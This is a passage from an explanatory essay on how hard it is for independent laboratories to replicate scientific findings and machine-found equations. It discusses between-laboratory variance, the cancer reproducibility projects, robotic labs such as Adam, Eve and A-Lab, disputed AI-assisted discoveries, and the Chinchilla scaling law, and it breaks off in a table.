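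Nova Fong of the University of Colorado's Anschutz Medical Campus did all the laboratory work, and the computational work was led from Cambridge, so different people ran the search and the experiment. But David Bentley, one of the paper's authors, is at the same campus as Fong, and the two co-wrote the 2022 study that supplied the original pausing data. The test therefore used new data, but from a laboratory that had an author on the paper and shared staff and its pause-mapping method with the source of the original data.

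The experiment also tested much less than an equation, since it checked only the direction of one effect and not its size. If the drug was certain to either increase or decrease pausing, a wrong hypothesis would have had an even chance of predicting the direction. A pass would therefore multiply the odds that the hypothesis was right by only about 2, compared with 19 in the earlier Bayesian example.

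The tiny p-values make it very unlikely that pausing differed between the treated and untreated cells only because of random variation from site to site, but they do not show that lost methylation was the cause. 5-azacytidine also gets into newly made RNA and can damage cells, which is a problem in a study of the enzyme that makes RNA. The thousands of sites came from two batches of cells, so they are little guide to how much the result would vary between laboratories.

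Saveliev and colleagues are fairly careful about the equation, describing it as an approximation that generates hypotheses, not an exact mechanism. The methylation effect appeared in 7 of 10 repeated searches on the original data and in 6 of 10 on a second biological replicate. In their abstract, they write that the experiment "supported" the hypothesis. But their slides for *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, van der Schaar and colleagues, 2026) use the heading "Discovery Confirmed by Wet-Lab Experiment", which is too strong for a test of one drug on one cell type in one laboratory.

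No unconnected laboratory made new measurements to test the equations in these five cases. The closest example is still Kent and colleagues' five iodides in the perovskite case.

The pausing hypothesis is a good candidate for such a test. Another laboratory could reduce methylation by disabling the enzymes that maintain it instead of using the drug, choose a different type of cell, and write its own analysis code. It could also ask the Cambridge team to state beforehand how large a change the equation predicts. Other predictions might not need a new experiment. The team's first equation, which distinguished pause sites from other places, implies that pausing is less likely where the DNA letter C or T occupies certain positions at or just before the site. Anyone with a separate map of pause sites could check that.

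## What happens when several laboratories repeat an experiment

A laboratory that tests another group's equation can get a different answer even when the equation is correct and both groups work carefully. Several large projects have repeated published experiments, or had laboratories run the same one side by side, to find out how common these disagreements are. The projects studied catalysts, cells and animals, not machine-found equations, but many of the same difficulties would arise in testing an equation.

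### Four laboratories and one catalyst

In 2026, SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California led a round robin, a study in which several laboratories carry out the same test and compare their results. The laboratories tested a rhodium-based catalyst that turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide, a first step in making fuel, to collect data for training AI models to predict how well catalysts perform. Zandonella (2026), in *For AI to drive science discoveries, highly reproducible data is key*, reports that groups at SLAC, Stanford University, Pennsylvania State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, used the same catalyst and followed protocols they had agreed on, but produced different amounts of carbon monoxide and of methane, an unwanted by-product.

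The teams reviewed their methods and found a handful of causes of the disagreement. One of the largest was how hard they had shaken or stirred the mixture. Their results became more consistent after they standardised further, and they now recommend closer agreement on reactor design, operating protocols and conditions. SLAC's account gives no figures for the spread before or after, so it does not show how much of the disagreement the extra standardisation removed.

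Suppose one of these laboratories had run a symbolic regression program on its results and published a formula for carbon monoxide output in terms of temperature and time. If that laboratory always stirred in the same way, the program could not have found that stirring mattered. The effect of stirring would have been hidden in the formula's constants, just as the star's mass was hidden in the formula for the solar system. A second laboratory that stirred harder would have concluded that the constants were wrong.

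Zandonella writes that a computer could not learn from four sets of data with different outcomes. That seems too strong, because a model can treat the laboratory as an input and estimate a correction for each one. But the model would have no correction for a fifth laboratory, and people want a law to predict results where nobody has measured yet.

The four laboratories were also collaborators, and Stanford operates SLAC for the US Department of Energy. Working together helped them find the stirring problem, but laboratories that can see each other's results may stop looking for mistakes once their numbers agree. A fifth group working only from the revised instructions would better test whether those instructions are complete.

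### Why extra laboratories are worth more than extra repeats

Statisticians separate two kinds of scatter. When one laboratory repeats a measurement, its readings vary around its own average, and the size of that variation is the within-laboratory variance, σ_r². Different laboratories' averages also vary around the true value, because of differences in things like stirring, calibration and technique. This is the between-laboratory variance, σ_L². (A variance is the square of a standard deviation, so σ_r and σ_L are the typical sizes of the two errors.)

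If L laboratories each make n repeats, the variance of their overall average is

σ_L²/L + σ_r²/(Ln).

Each laboratory's average differs from the true value by an offset specific to that laboratory, with variance σ_L², plus the random error that remains after n repeats, with variance σ_r²/n. Averaging the results of L laboratories divides both variances by L if the laboratories' errors are independent. More repeats in the same laboratory reduce only the second variance.

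The table assumes that σ_L is 5 per cent and σ_r is 2 per cent.

| Design | Measurements in total | Between-laboratory term | Within-laboratory term | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 laboratory, 100 repeats | 100 | 25 | 0.04 | 5.0% |
| 4 laboratories, 5 repeats each | 20 | 6.25 | 0.2 | 2.5% |
| 20 laboratories, 1 measurement each | 20 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 1.2% |

Four laboratories halve a single laboratory's error with a fifth of the measurements. Suppose one formula predicts a value of 100 and its rival predicts 108. A single laboratory's average will usually fall within about 10 of the true value, so it can't distinguish the two formulas. The average of four laboratories will usually fall within 5, which is enough if they already know how large σ_L is. If they have to estimate σ_L from their own four averages, the usual statistical correction widens the range to about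 8, which makes the result borderline. If the rival predicted 103, distinguishing the formulas would take something like the 20 laboratories in the bottom row.

A laboratory working alone also cannot detect its own offset. After 100 repeats, the scatter in its results suggests an error of only 0.2 per cent. If its instruments read 4 per cent high and the true value is 100, it will report 104.0 ± 0.2 and confidently reject both formulas.

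One laboratory is enough to settle some disputes, though. Suppose two formulas both say that one quantity rises as a power of another, but one gives the exponent as 1.50 and the other as 1.51. Over a tenfold range, the increases they predict differ by 2.3 per cent. A laboratory that makes 50 measurements at each end of the range can measure the ratio between the two ends to within about 0.4 per cent. If its instruments read 4 per cent high at both ends, the error cancels in the ratio. A single careful laboratory can therefore often test the shape of an equation much better than its constants. The error doesn't cancel if the offset changes along the range, as it might if stirring mattered more in a hot reactor than in a cool one.

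The variance formula also assumes that the laboratories do not share mistakes. If half of the between-laboratory variance in the example came from a fault they all shared, four laboratories would have a typical error of 4.0 per cent instead of 2.5. Even with a thousand laboratories, the error would not fall below 3.5 per cent.

Standardising materials across laboratories can hide problems with the materials themselves. Berkeley Lab's *EcoFABs Could Help Fuel AI in Agriculture* describes an international trial of small plastic chambers for growing plants along with their root microbes. The organisers sent kits to laboratories in the United States, Germany and Australia. Every kit held the same seeds, the same mix of 16 or 17 microbes and a detailed written procedure. Berkeley Lab reports that the results matched, which is hard to achieve with living organisms and shows that people in different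 places can follow the procedure. But if the seeds were unusual, every laboratory would have had the same unusual seeds, and their agreement would not reveal it.

Laboratories can use identical kits to find out whether the instructions work. To test a law, they then need to use different seeds, chambers and suppliers, and they should expect their results to vary more.

### Disagreement over the strength of gravity

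Even the most careful laboratories can disagree by more than their stated errors allow, as they have when measuring the gravitational constant G. Newton's law gives the gravitational force between two masses as Gm₁m₂/r², where G has to be measured. In the classic method, a physicist hangs a small object from a thin fibre, places heavy weights nearby and measures how far the fibre twists. This is difficult because the force is tiny, nothing can block the pull of other objects in the building, and the fibre is not a perfect spring.

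These are some of the published values, in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻².

| Group | Year | G | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| JILA, Colorado | 2010 | 6.67234 | 0.00014 |
| International Bureau of Weights and Measures, near Paris | 2013 | 6.67545 | 0.00018 |
| Huazhong University of Science and Technology, Wuhan, first method | 2018 | 6.67418 | 0.00008 |
| The same university, second method | 2018 | 6.67448 | 0.00008 |

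The top two values differ by about 0.05 per cent, which is 14 times their combined stated uncertainty. Even the results from the two methods in Wuhan differ by almost three times their combined uncertainty. CODATA, the committee that recommends values for physical constants, dealt with the conflict in 2018 by multiplying every group's stated uncertainty by 3.9 before averaging the results.

A laboratory's stated error covers the sources of error its staff have thought of, while the scatter between laboratories also reflects sources nobody has identified. A tester who compares a formula with one published measurement should therefore be cautious about treating the stated error as the whole error.

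Newton's law still works for most purposes despite the dispute over G. Physicists can test whether the force falls with the square of the distance by comparing forces at different distances in one laboratory, because G cancels in the ratio. To predict the planets' orbits, astronomers need only the product of G and the Sun's mass, which they know far more precisely than either separately. But if a program proposed a theory that predicted G to six digits, physicists could not settle whether it was right using the existing measurements.

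### The experimenters' regress

When laboratories disagree, someone has to decide which of them did the experiment properly. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that this can be circular, a problem he called the experimenters' regress. A good experiment is one that gives the right result, but when the right result is in dispute, people can find it only by doing a good experiment. The regress is a form of Duhem's problem of the doubtful background assumption, and scientists have to argue it out with each other.

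Collins developed the idea partly by studying British laboratories that tried to build a new kind of carbon dioxide laser in the early 1970s. He found that nobody succeeded using only published descriptions. The successful builders had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser. The laser worked only if a particular electrical lead was short. At first nobody knew that this mattered, but builders who copied a working machine got it right without realising. The lead's length was a hidden variable, like the stirring in the SLAC study.

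The laser builders avoided the regress because everyone could recognise a working laser from its powerful beam, so a builder who got no beam knew that the machine was at fault. Collins contrasted this with the search for gravitational waves. From 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large aluminium bars, but other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Physicists did not know whether waves strong enough to detect were reaching the Earth, so they could not tell from the results alone whose detectors were working. Collins concluded that scientists had settled the matter partly through persuasion and judgements about each other's competence.

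The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that scientists can judge an instrument without knowing the answer to the disputed question, by calibrating it with a signal of known strength. Weber's critics sent artificial pulses of energy into their bars and detected them, and their method of analysis picked out these pulses better than Weber's did. Weber objected that real waves might produce a different kind of signal, for which his method would be better. But his critics had also tried his method on their own data and still found nothing. There were other reasons to doubt Weber's results. He had reported simultaneous signals at his detector and another group's, but he had misunderstood how the other group recorded the time, and the signals were actually hours apart.

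Franklin's argument about Weber seems stronger than Collins's. But Collins is right that calibration assumes the test signal resembles the real one in the ways that matter, and for a new phenomenon people may not know whether it does.

An explicit equation makes calibration easier. Two rival formulas usually agree under some conditions, and a laboratory can test its equipment under those conditions first. For example, the textbook formula for a pendulum's period and the exact one give almost the same result for small swings. A laboratory that gets the expected period at 5 degrees has checked its clock and its measurement of length, so supporters of either formula should take its result at 90 degrees seriously.

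### Repeating cancer experiments

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, tried to escape the regress by seeking agreement on the design of each replication before it began. Its organisers chose influential laboratory studies published between 2010 and 2012 and sent their plan for each replication to expert reviewers, often including the original authors. The journal *eLife* would publish the result whatever it was. Nobody could then dismiss a replication as badly designed just because of its result without contradicting an earlier judgement of the design.

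Some reviewers have criticized a replication's methods only after seeing its result. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of drugs on cells from Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer. The replication team could not get all the original cell lines, and the reviewers raised no concerns about the substitutes it proposed. When the replication found no significant effect, reviewers said the substitute cells might explain the result and asked the team to call it inconclusive. They also objected to the timing of one experiment, although it matched the original study. The team reported these possibilities but refused to change its description of the result.

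The larger problem was getting that far. The organisers wanted to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers, and completed 50 experiments from 23.

| Stage | Experiments remaining | Main obstacles before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 193 | Missing details and materials, unhelpful authors, rising costs |
| Plan submitted to reviewers | 97 | Two plans rejected and one not resubmitted |
| Plan accepted | 87 | 11 experiments never started |
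| Experiment started | 76 | Procedures that did not work as described, costs |
| Completed | 50 | |

None of the 193 experiments was published in enough detail for the team to design a replication without asking the original authors for help. The authors did not reply or gave no help for 32 per cent of the experiments, and were extremely helpful for 26 per cent. The team could not get any original data for 68 per cent of the experiments. Negotiations over the legal agreement for sharing one piece of DNA lasted more than a year, and the team eventually made the DNA itself.

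Approved plans often failed in the laboratory as well. Two-thirds of the experiments the team started needed changes, and the team could fully make those changes in only 41 per cent of them. In one case the plan required at least 80 per cent of the cancer cells to carry a working copy of an added gene before the main experiment began. The team tried new cells, new DNA and the original authors' suggestions, never reached 80 per cent, and stopped. The requirement was a check of the kind Franklin recommends, because the team could tell from it, without looking at the disputed result, that the experiment was not working. It also left the original claim untested. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* counts 11 papers with accepted plans that the team did not finish. Four of them produced no experimental results.

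An equation would have removed only some of these obstacles. It gives the expected result as a number, so a tester does not have to guess the size of an effect from a graph, but the tester still needs cells, mice and the details of the procedure.

### What counts as success

The 50 completed experiments measured 158 separate effects, such as whether a drug shrank tumours or prolonged survival. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that where the original study had found an effect, the median effect was 85 per cent smaller in the replications.

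The proportion of replications that succeeded depends on the definition of success. Nosek and Errington (2017), in *Making sense of replications*, had already asked what should count as the same result, and the project used several definitions. The table covers effects that the original papers reported as real and supported with numbers.

| Definition of success | Replications that succeeded |
|---|---|
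| Effect in the same direction | 79% |
| Data from both studies, combined, show a significant effect | 62% |
| New effect within the range predicted from the original, allowing for error in both | 58% |
| Statistically significant effect in the same direction | 43% |
| New effect within the original study's margin of error | 43% |
| Original effect within the replication's margin of error | 18% |
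| New effect at least as large as the original | 3% |

The 79 per cent in the top row is less impressive than it looks, because pure noise would give the right direction half the time. Combining the original and new data also favours the original claim, since a large original effect can outweigh a small new one. If the original effects had been accurate, about 87 per cent of the replications should have been statistically significant in the right direction, but only 43 per cent were. Allowing for real differences between the original experiments and the replications lowered the expected figure only to 85 per cent, so ordinary variation between laboratories does not seem to explain the gap.

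An equation that predicts an amount has to pass the harder tests in this table. The experiment on gene copying and methylation checked only the direction of an effect, which was the easiest test for these cancer studies to pass. When a replication also checked the size of the original effect, the success rate could be as low as 18 per cent.

Selective publication probably accounts for part of the shrinkage. Suppose the true effect is 1, each study has a typical error of 1, and scientists publish only results above 2. The published results will average about 2.5, while replications published whatever their results will average 1, which is 60 per cent smaller. A program that searches millions of formulas and keeps the one with the best fit selects in a similar way, so its formula should do somewhat worse on fresh data even when it is roughly right.

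Of the 15 original findings of no effect, 12 held up on at least three of the five definitions of success that applied to both null and positive findings, compared with 39 of the 97 positive findings. Errington and colleagues stress that neither a failed nor a successful replication settles whether a finding is true, since every version of an experiment may share the same flaw. They also cite earlier attempts by the drug companies Bayer and Amgen, which confirmed only 25 and 11 per cent, respectively, of the promising findings they tried to repeat. The companies released very little about which studies had failed or how they had tested them, so outsiders couldn't check their results.

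Unlike the cancer project, the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative set out to repeat each experiment in several laboratories, which makes it easier to tell a false claim from one laboratory's bad luck. The experiments came from Brazilian biomedical papers. More than 50 laboratories took part, and three were meant to attempt each experiment. To keep this manageable, the organisers concentrated on three common methods: a test of whether cells survive, a measurement of gene activity, and a maze that measures anxiety in rodents. An independent committee excluded attempts that strayed too far from the plan, which left 97 valid replications of 47 experiments.

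The initiative reported in 2025 that between 15 and 45 per cent of the experiments replicated, depending on the definition of replication. The original effects were on average about 60 per cent larger than those in the replications. Many experiments ended up with fewer than three valid replications, so the project had less information than planned about the differences between laboratories, even though it was designed to measure them.

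### A robot that retests published findings

Automation might make replication cheaper. For *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot* (2022), Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues used Eve, a robotic laboratory system built for early drug research. King, a co-author, regards Eve as the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories. In this study, Eve did not choose its own experiments, and people did some of the work by hand.

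A text-mining program read 12,260 papers on breast cancer and extracted about 36,000 statements of the form "this drug raises (or lowers) the activity of this gene". The researchers chose 74 of medical interest. Two teams, working months apart, used Eve to treat two kinds of breast cancer cells with each drug and measure the gene's activity. They counted how many repeats showed a rise and how many showed a fall. If a drug has no effect, a rise and a fall are equally likely, so six repeats would all go in the same direction only about 3 per cent of the time.

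For 43 of the 74 statements, at least one team found a significant change in at least one kind of cell. If none of the drugs had any effect, chance should have produced such a result for about 14 statements at most, since each statement had up to four tests and each test had a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

The change also had to be in the direction the paper had reported. The study lists 22 results that met this condition, 6 in the same kind of cell as the original experiment and 16 in a different kind. These results concern 21 different statements, because one drug's effect on one gene appears in both groups. In about a dozen other cases, the gene's activity changed in the opposite direction. If the published directions had been random guesses, a split at least this favourable would occur roughly one time in ten. The results are therefore only modest evidence that the published statements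 were right.

The two teams also seldom confirmed each other's results. Both found a significant change in the same kind of cell in only two cases. One was the effect of the cancer drug SAHA on the gene CCND1, which Roper and colleagues consider perhaps their best-supported result. In the other, both teams found the opposite of the published statement, but the original paper described a different version of the gene. Small numbers of repeats may explain some of the lack of agreement, since a team with only six needed all of them to change in the same direction for a significant result.

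Roper and colleagues also describe two accidental discoveries. Their text-mining program misread some papers and extracted two claims about a plant compound, silibinin, that human readers could not find in them. Eve tested both and found significant changes. Random scatter is an unlikely explanation, since the probabilities of getting such results by chance were about 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 8,000. But each result came from one team in one laboratory, where the same equipment could have produced the same error every time, and the figures don't account for variation between laboratories.

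Eve tested the published statements in a separate laboratory, but another laboratory would have to repeat Eve's own discoveries. A failure to match a paper's result is also hard to interpret, because cell lines with the same name can change over the years in different laboratories.

### Time and money

In the cancer project, a paper took an average of 197 weeks to go from selection to an accepted replication study. Experiments took up 90 of those weeks. Planning, reviews, preparation and writing took the other 107. The final cost was about $53,000 per experiment, or about $17,000 for each of the 158 effects. At about $53,000 each, four laboratories repeating the same experiment would spend more than $200,000 in total.

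Testing Eve's 74 statements took about 18 months, or roughly one a week. Roper and colleagues estimate that a larger automated system could test all 36,000 in five years for about $10 million, or $278 each. Nobody had built such a system, and each statement concerns one gene in a dish of cells, while many of the cancer project's experiments used live mice. Roper and colleagues also put the cancer project's cost at about $53,000 per paper, but Errington and colleagues give that figure per experiment, which works out at about $115,000 per completed paper.

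Testing an AI-proposed equation about tumours in mice would cost about as much as testing any other claim about such tumours, though it could cost far less if the equation uses quantities the laboratory routinely measures.

Errington and colleagues consider $53,000 modest compared with the cost of further research on a finding that turns out to be wrong. One institute retested more than 100 potential drugs for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, in mice after earlier studies had reported benefits, and found that none worked. Eight of these drugs had also failed in clinical trials, which cost millions of dollars and involved thousands of patients. Errington and colleagues suggest concentrating replication on the small share of findings that attract new investment. The same approach would suit machine-found equations, since most of them will never matter enough to need testing by a second laboratory.

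## Results that only the proposing laboratory could produce

Sometimes a second laboratory wants to test a result but has no practical way to do so. This is a particular risk with machine-run laboratories, where robots can do in days what would take a person months. The best-documented results from these laboratories are mostly new materials, recipes, and hypotheses about what a gene or chemical does, and very few are equations. These results are still relevant because testing an equation requires much the same resources, namely samples, equipment, a written procedure and money.

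In most of these cases, researchers made both a claim about the world, such as that a compound exists or a recipe works, and a claim about the machine, such as that it made the discovery by itself or succeeds 71 per cent of the time. Outsiders have often been able to check the claims about the world but have had much more trouble checking those about the machines.

### Adam's yeast genes

In the 2000s, Ross King's group built Adam, a robotic laboratory for studying baker's yeast. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment. Biologists knew that yeast cells carry out certain chemical reactions, but not which genes produce the enzymes that catalyze them. *Genesis* (2024), a later paper from the group, calls these enzymes "locally orphan enzymes".

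Adam stored existing knowledge about yeast as logical statements and worked out which genes might produce each missing enzyme. It then grew strains that each lacked one of those genes, with and without particular nutrients, and compared their growth with that of normal yeast. King and colleagues reported in *The Automation of Science* (2009) that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found statistical support for 12 that had no earlier evidence.

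The team checked some of these conclusions by hand. Adam had linked three genes to an enzyme that acts on aminoadipate, a compound that yeast uses to make lysine. The researchers purified the genes' proteins and confirmed that the proteins carried out the enzyme's reaction. Because they used a different method, a fault in Adam's growth measurements could not have caused the agreement. But the researchers had also built Adam, so they had a stake in the result.

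A literature search showed that biologists already had strong evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses. Adam had treated those questions as open because its database was incomplete. It was encouraging that Adam had reached known answers without having them in its database, but it could check whether a hypothesis was new only against its own records.

Other laboratories can test Adam's conclusions about individual genes without using Adam. Suppliers sell yeast strains with single genes removed, and biochemists routinely purify proteins and measure what they do. The robots mattered for the scale of the search, because Adam could start more than a thousand growth experiments a day.

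### Forty-one materials in 17 days

In November 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *Nature* that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 new inorganic compounds. The lab had attempted 58 compounds in 17 days, running 21 experiments a day, according to Chemistry World (2024). Robots mixed and heated powders, and software checked whether each target compound had formed and changed the recipe if it had not. The team took its targets from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystals, and chose ones marked as missing from the main catalogue of known crystal structures.

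The software identified the products by powder x-ray diffraction. Crystals reflect x-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on how their atoms are spaced, so each powder gives a pattern of peaks. In Rietveld refinement, a computer starts with a proposed structure and adjusts its details until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as well as possible. A good fit supports the proposed structure, but a different structure may fit equally well.

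Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, soon raised doubts on social media about the analysis. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then contacted him, and they worked with colleagues on a fuller examination. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), discusses the original 41 compounds and two more that A-Lab made with human help, and concludes that none of the 43 was new. The table shows the problems the team found in the 36 compounds that A-Lab had classed as full successes.

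| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| A known compound has the same atoms in a less ordered arrangement, and nothing shows that A-Lab made the ordered one | 24 |
| A-Lab identified the compound correctly, but other people had already reported it | 3 |

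Many of the compounds had more than one problem, and 35 of the 36 had at least one.

The most common problem involved the order of the metal atoms. In the predicted structure of Mg₃NiO₄, for example, magnesium and nickel atoms have fixed places. If they occupy those places at random instead, the substance is a mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for many years. The ordered version should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, and A-Lab's pattern did not have one.

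Leeman and colleagues also used an old equation, Vegard's law, to work out what A-Lab had probably made. Under this law, the size of a mixed crystal's repeating unit lies between those of its ingredients, in proportion to the mixture. The repeating cube is 4.214 Å wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å in nickel oxide. For three parts magnesium to one part nickel, the law gives 4.203 Å, which is the width in A-Lab's own file. Because the law is explicit, outsiders could apply it to a published number without A-Lab's software or samples.

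For most of this work, they didn't have the original data files and had to trace the x-ray patterns from the published figures. Their software had trouble picking out the green dots that marked the measurements, so they reconstructed the measurements by adding the fitted curve to the plotted errors. They acknowledge that this gave them lower-quality data and that others might improve on their fits.

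Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, had already replied to Palgrave in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the results. Chemistry World quotes him as having "no doubt" that a person could do a better refinement. He said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable aim, but the claim to have made 41 new materials depended on the refinements being good enough.

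In January 2026 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues corrected the original paper in *Author Correction*. They removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake. They re-analysed the patterns for the other 40 by hand and concluded that the software had been right about 36. X-ray diffraction alone could not settle the other four. The success rate fell from 41 out of 58 (71 per cent) to 36 out of 57 (63 per cent). The team also explained that it had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science", and replaced "novel materials" in the title with "inorganic materials".

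The correction and the outside criticism are partly compatible. The correction says that A-Lab usually made the compound it was trying to make, while the critics' main conclusion is that other people had made these compounds before. But they seem to disagree about some identifications. This may partly depend on whether a disordered version of the target counts as a success, since the original team had fitted disordered structures to some of its patterns. The team had better data than its critics but was judging its own work, although reviewers for *Nature* assessed the new analysis.

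### What the samples could have added

Both the criticism and the correction only re-analysed existing x-ray measurements, but they resolved a surprising amount. Anyone could see that a predicted peak was missing, or search the catalogues for an earlier report of the same compound. In Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, the peak at 18.4 degrees should be 59 per cent as high as the tallest peak if the structure is ordered, and 33 per cent if it is disordered. Even a pattern traced from a figure is good enough to detect a difference that large.

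For some compounds, even perfect copies of the data would not have shown which material had been made. One target contained lead, tin and antimony. X-rays scatter from electrons, and a tin atom has 50 of them while an antimony atom has 51, so swapping the two hardly changes the pattern. Leeman and colleagues show that the ordered and disordered versions of the compound should look almost identical. They prefer the disordered version because chemists already knew of it. This is a sensible choice, but it does not rule out the ordered version, which would be new. To do that, someone would need to study the powder with another technique, just as rival formulas that fit the same data need new measurements to separate them.

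Another laboratory could also make its own powder from the recipe, without a robot, to test whether the recipe produces the ordered compound. If the recipe did not, the laboratory still could not be sure what A-Lab had made, because its own furnace might have heated or cooled the powder differently.

### Recent results and who could repeat them

King is also senior author of a 2026 study from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes a system that searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for logical patterns. The researchers combined these patterns with measurements of the chemicals in yeast cells to obtain 1,933 hypotheses involving 16 amino acids, then chose hypotheses about five of the amino acids to test. A language model helped design the experiments, and robots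 did much of the physical work, although people had to move sample plates between machines.

Some predictions failed. For example, arginine did not protect yeast from lithium, and glutamate did not protect it from formic acid. When the researchers fed the formic acid results back into the system, it suggested aminoadipate, the compound in Adam's earlier work. In a new experiment, yeast exposed to formic acid grew about 7 per cent better for each extra millimole of aminoadipate per litre.

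That number is close to being an equation, and many yeast laboratories could test it, because formic acid and aminoadipate are commercially available and measuring growth requires only common equipment. If the relationship is linear, 3 millimoles per litre should improve growth by about 21 per cent. A tester would need to know the strain, the amount of acid and the range over which the researchers expect the relationship to be linear. It would be much harder to check all 1,933 hypotheses, or to show that another team's system would have arrived at the same ones.

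In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a better recipe for making proteins from the contents of broken-up cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how they connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. The new recipe cut the cost per gram by 40 per cent and raised the amount of protein per litre by 27 per cent. R&D World reports that, after 36,000 reactions over six months, the new cost was $422 per gram for a fluorescent protein that researchers often use as a benchmark.

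OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls repeated rounds of experiments the bottleneck in much of the life sciences. Testing the final recipe takes far fewer experiments than finding it. The test is worth doing because the best result of a large search is likely to be partly luck. If someone ran 36,000 identical reactions and each measurement had a random error of 10 per cent, the highest reading would be about 40 per cent above the average. Researchers can guard against this by measuring the winning recipe again.

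Ginkgo Bioworks sells the improved mix, so customers can measure the yield themselves. They would still depend on Ginkgo's samples, and a more independent test would start from separately bought ingredients. The cost per gram is harder to replicate than the yield because it depends on what each laboratory pays for supplies.

In a project between the Polish company Molecule.one and Google DeepMind, the Gemini 4 Argon model and Molecule.one's system, Maria, developed a reaction that removes a nitrogen atom from a molecule and joins two carbon atoms. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that the first 384 experiments did not work as planned. Chemists traced the problem to two incompatible ingredients present in nearly every experiment. After the chemists and the AI systems changed the recipe, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, then six of seven in a single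 container.

Nearly all of the 384 robotic experiments shared one mistake, so they cannot be counted as 384 independent tests. The six successes out of seven are encouraging, but the true success rate could be anywhere from about 40 to almost 100 per cent.

Inc. Russia reports that the project produced 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. As with Adam and A-Lab, a compound missing from those catalogues may still be known to science. The reaction itself should be much easier to check, because an organic chemistry laboratory could try it by hand on a few compounds if it had the full procedure.

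The company's earlier project with OpenAI should be even easier to repeat. GPT-5.4 suggested adding a mild oxidising agent, TEMPO, to a reaction that joins carbon to nitrogen. OpenAI says such bonds are common in medicines, but the reaction works better for some classes of molecule than for others. According to R&D World, TEMPO improved the reaction, and a cheaper related compound performed about as well. A chemist can test this by running the reaction with and without the additive.

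### Two claims to the same enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its AI model had found an unusual arrangement of DNA "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The arrangement includes a gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, next to a series of repeated DNA sequences. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for gene editing. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Anthropic claimed that Claude was apparently the first to recognise key features of the larger system.

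Scripps News reports that 950 AI agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 reverse transcriptases and narrowed them to 20. One agent then noticed repeated sequences. Anthropic's scientists tested the finding in their laboratory, but they have not established what the system does, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work.

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that, according to Mestre, his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had deliberately taken the work. He said the information might have reached the model through training,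 but he thought it more likely that Anthropic's scientists had relied on more existing knowledge, and guided the search more closely, than the announcement suggested.

The two groups' agreement is good evidence that the pattern is real if they worked separately, but much weaker evidence if information passed from one to the other. Biologists can check whether the pattern exists without knowing which happened. Once they have the sequences, they can look for the repeats themselves, and they can order the DNA from a supplier to study what it does.

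Other laboratories cannot check how Claude found the pattern unless Anthropic lets them see the prompts, the agents' records and the relevant training data. Hillar and Sommer had a similar difficulty with the pendulum laws. The equations were sound, but the published account of the program did not explain how it had found them.

### Scaling laws for AI models

Scaling laws are equations that predict how an AI model's performance depends on things like its size and the amount of training data. The best-known example comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, and takes its name from their Chinchilla model:

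L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, used to train it. The other letters are constants. People chose the shape of this formula and fitted the constants to more than 400 training runs. Although a machine didn't find the equation, it is a clear example of an explicit law that is expensive to test.

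Developers use the law to decide how to spend a fixed amount of computing power. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a larger model has to train on less text. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tried to check the constants. They did not have the original results, so they extracted about 240 points from a published graph, using the colour of each dot to estimate its loss. The table compares the constants, and its last column shows the best use of Chinchilla's computing budget according to each version.

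| Version | E | A | α | B | β | Best model for the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 32 billion parameters, 3.0 trillion tokens |
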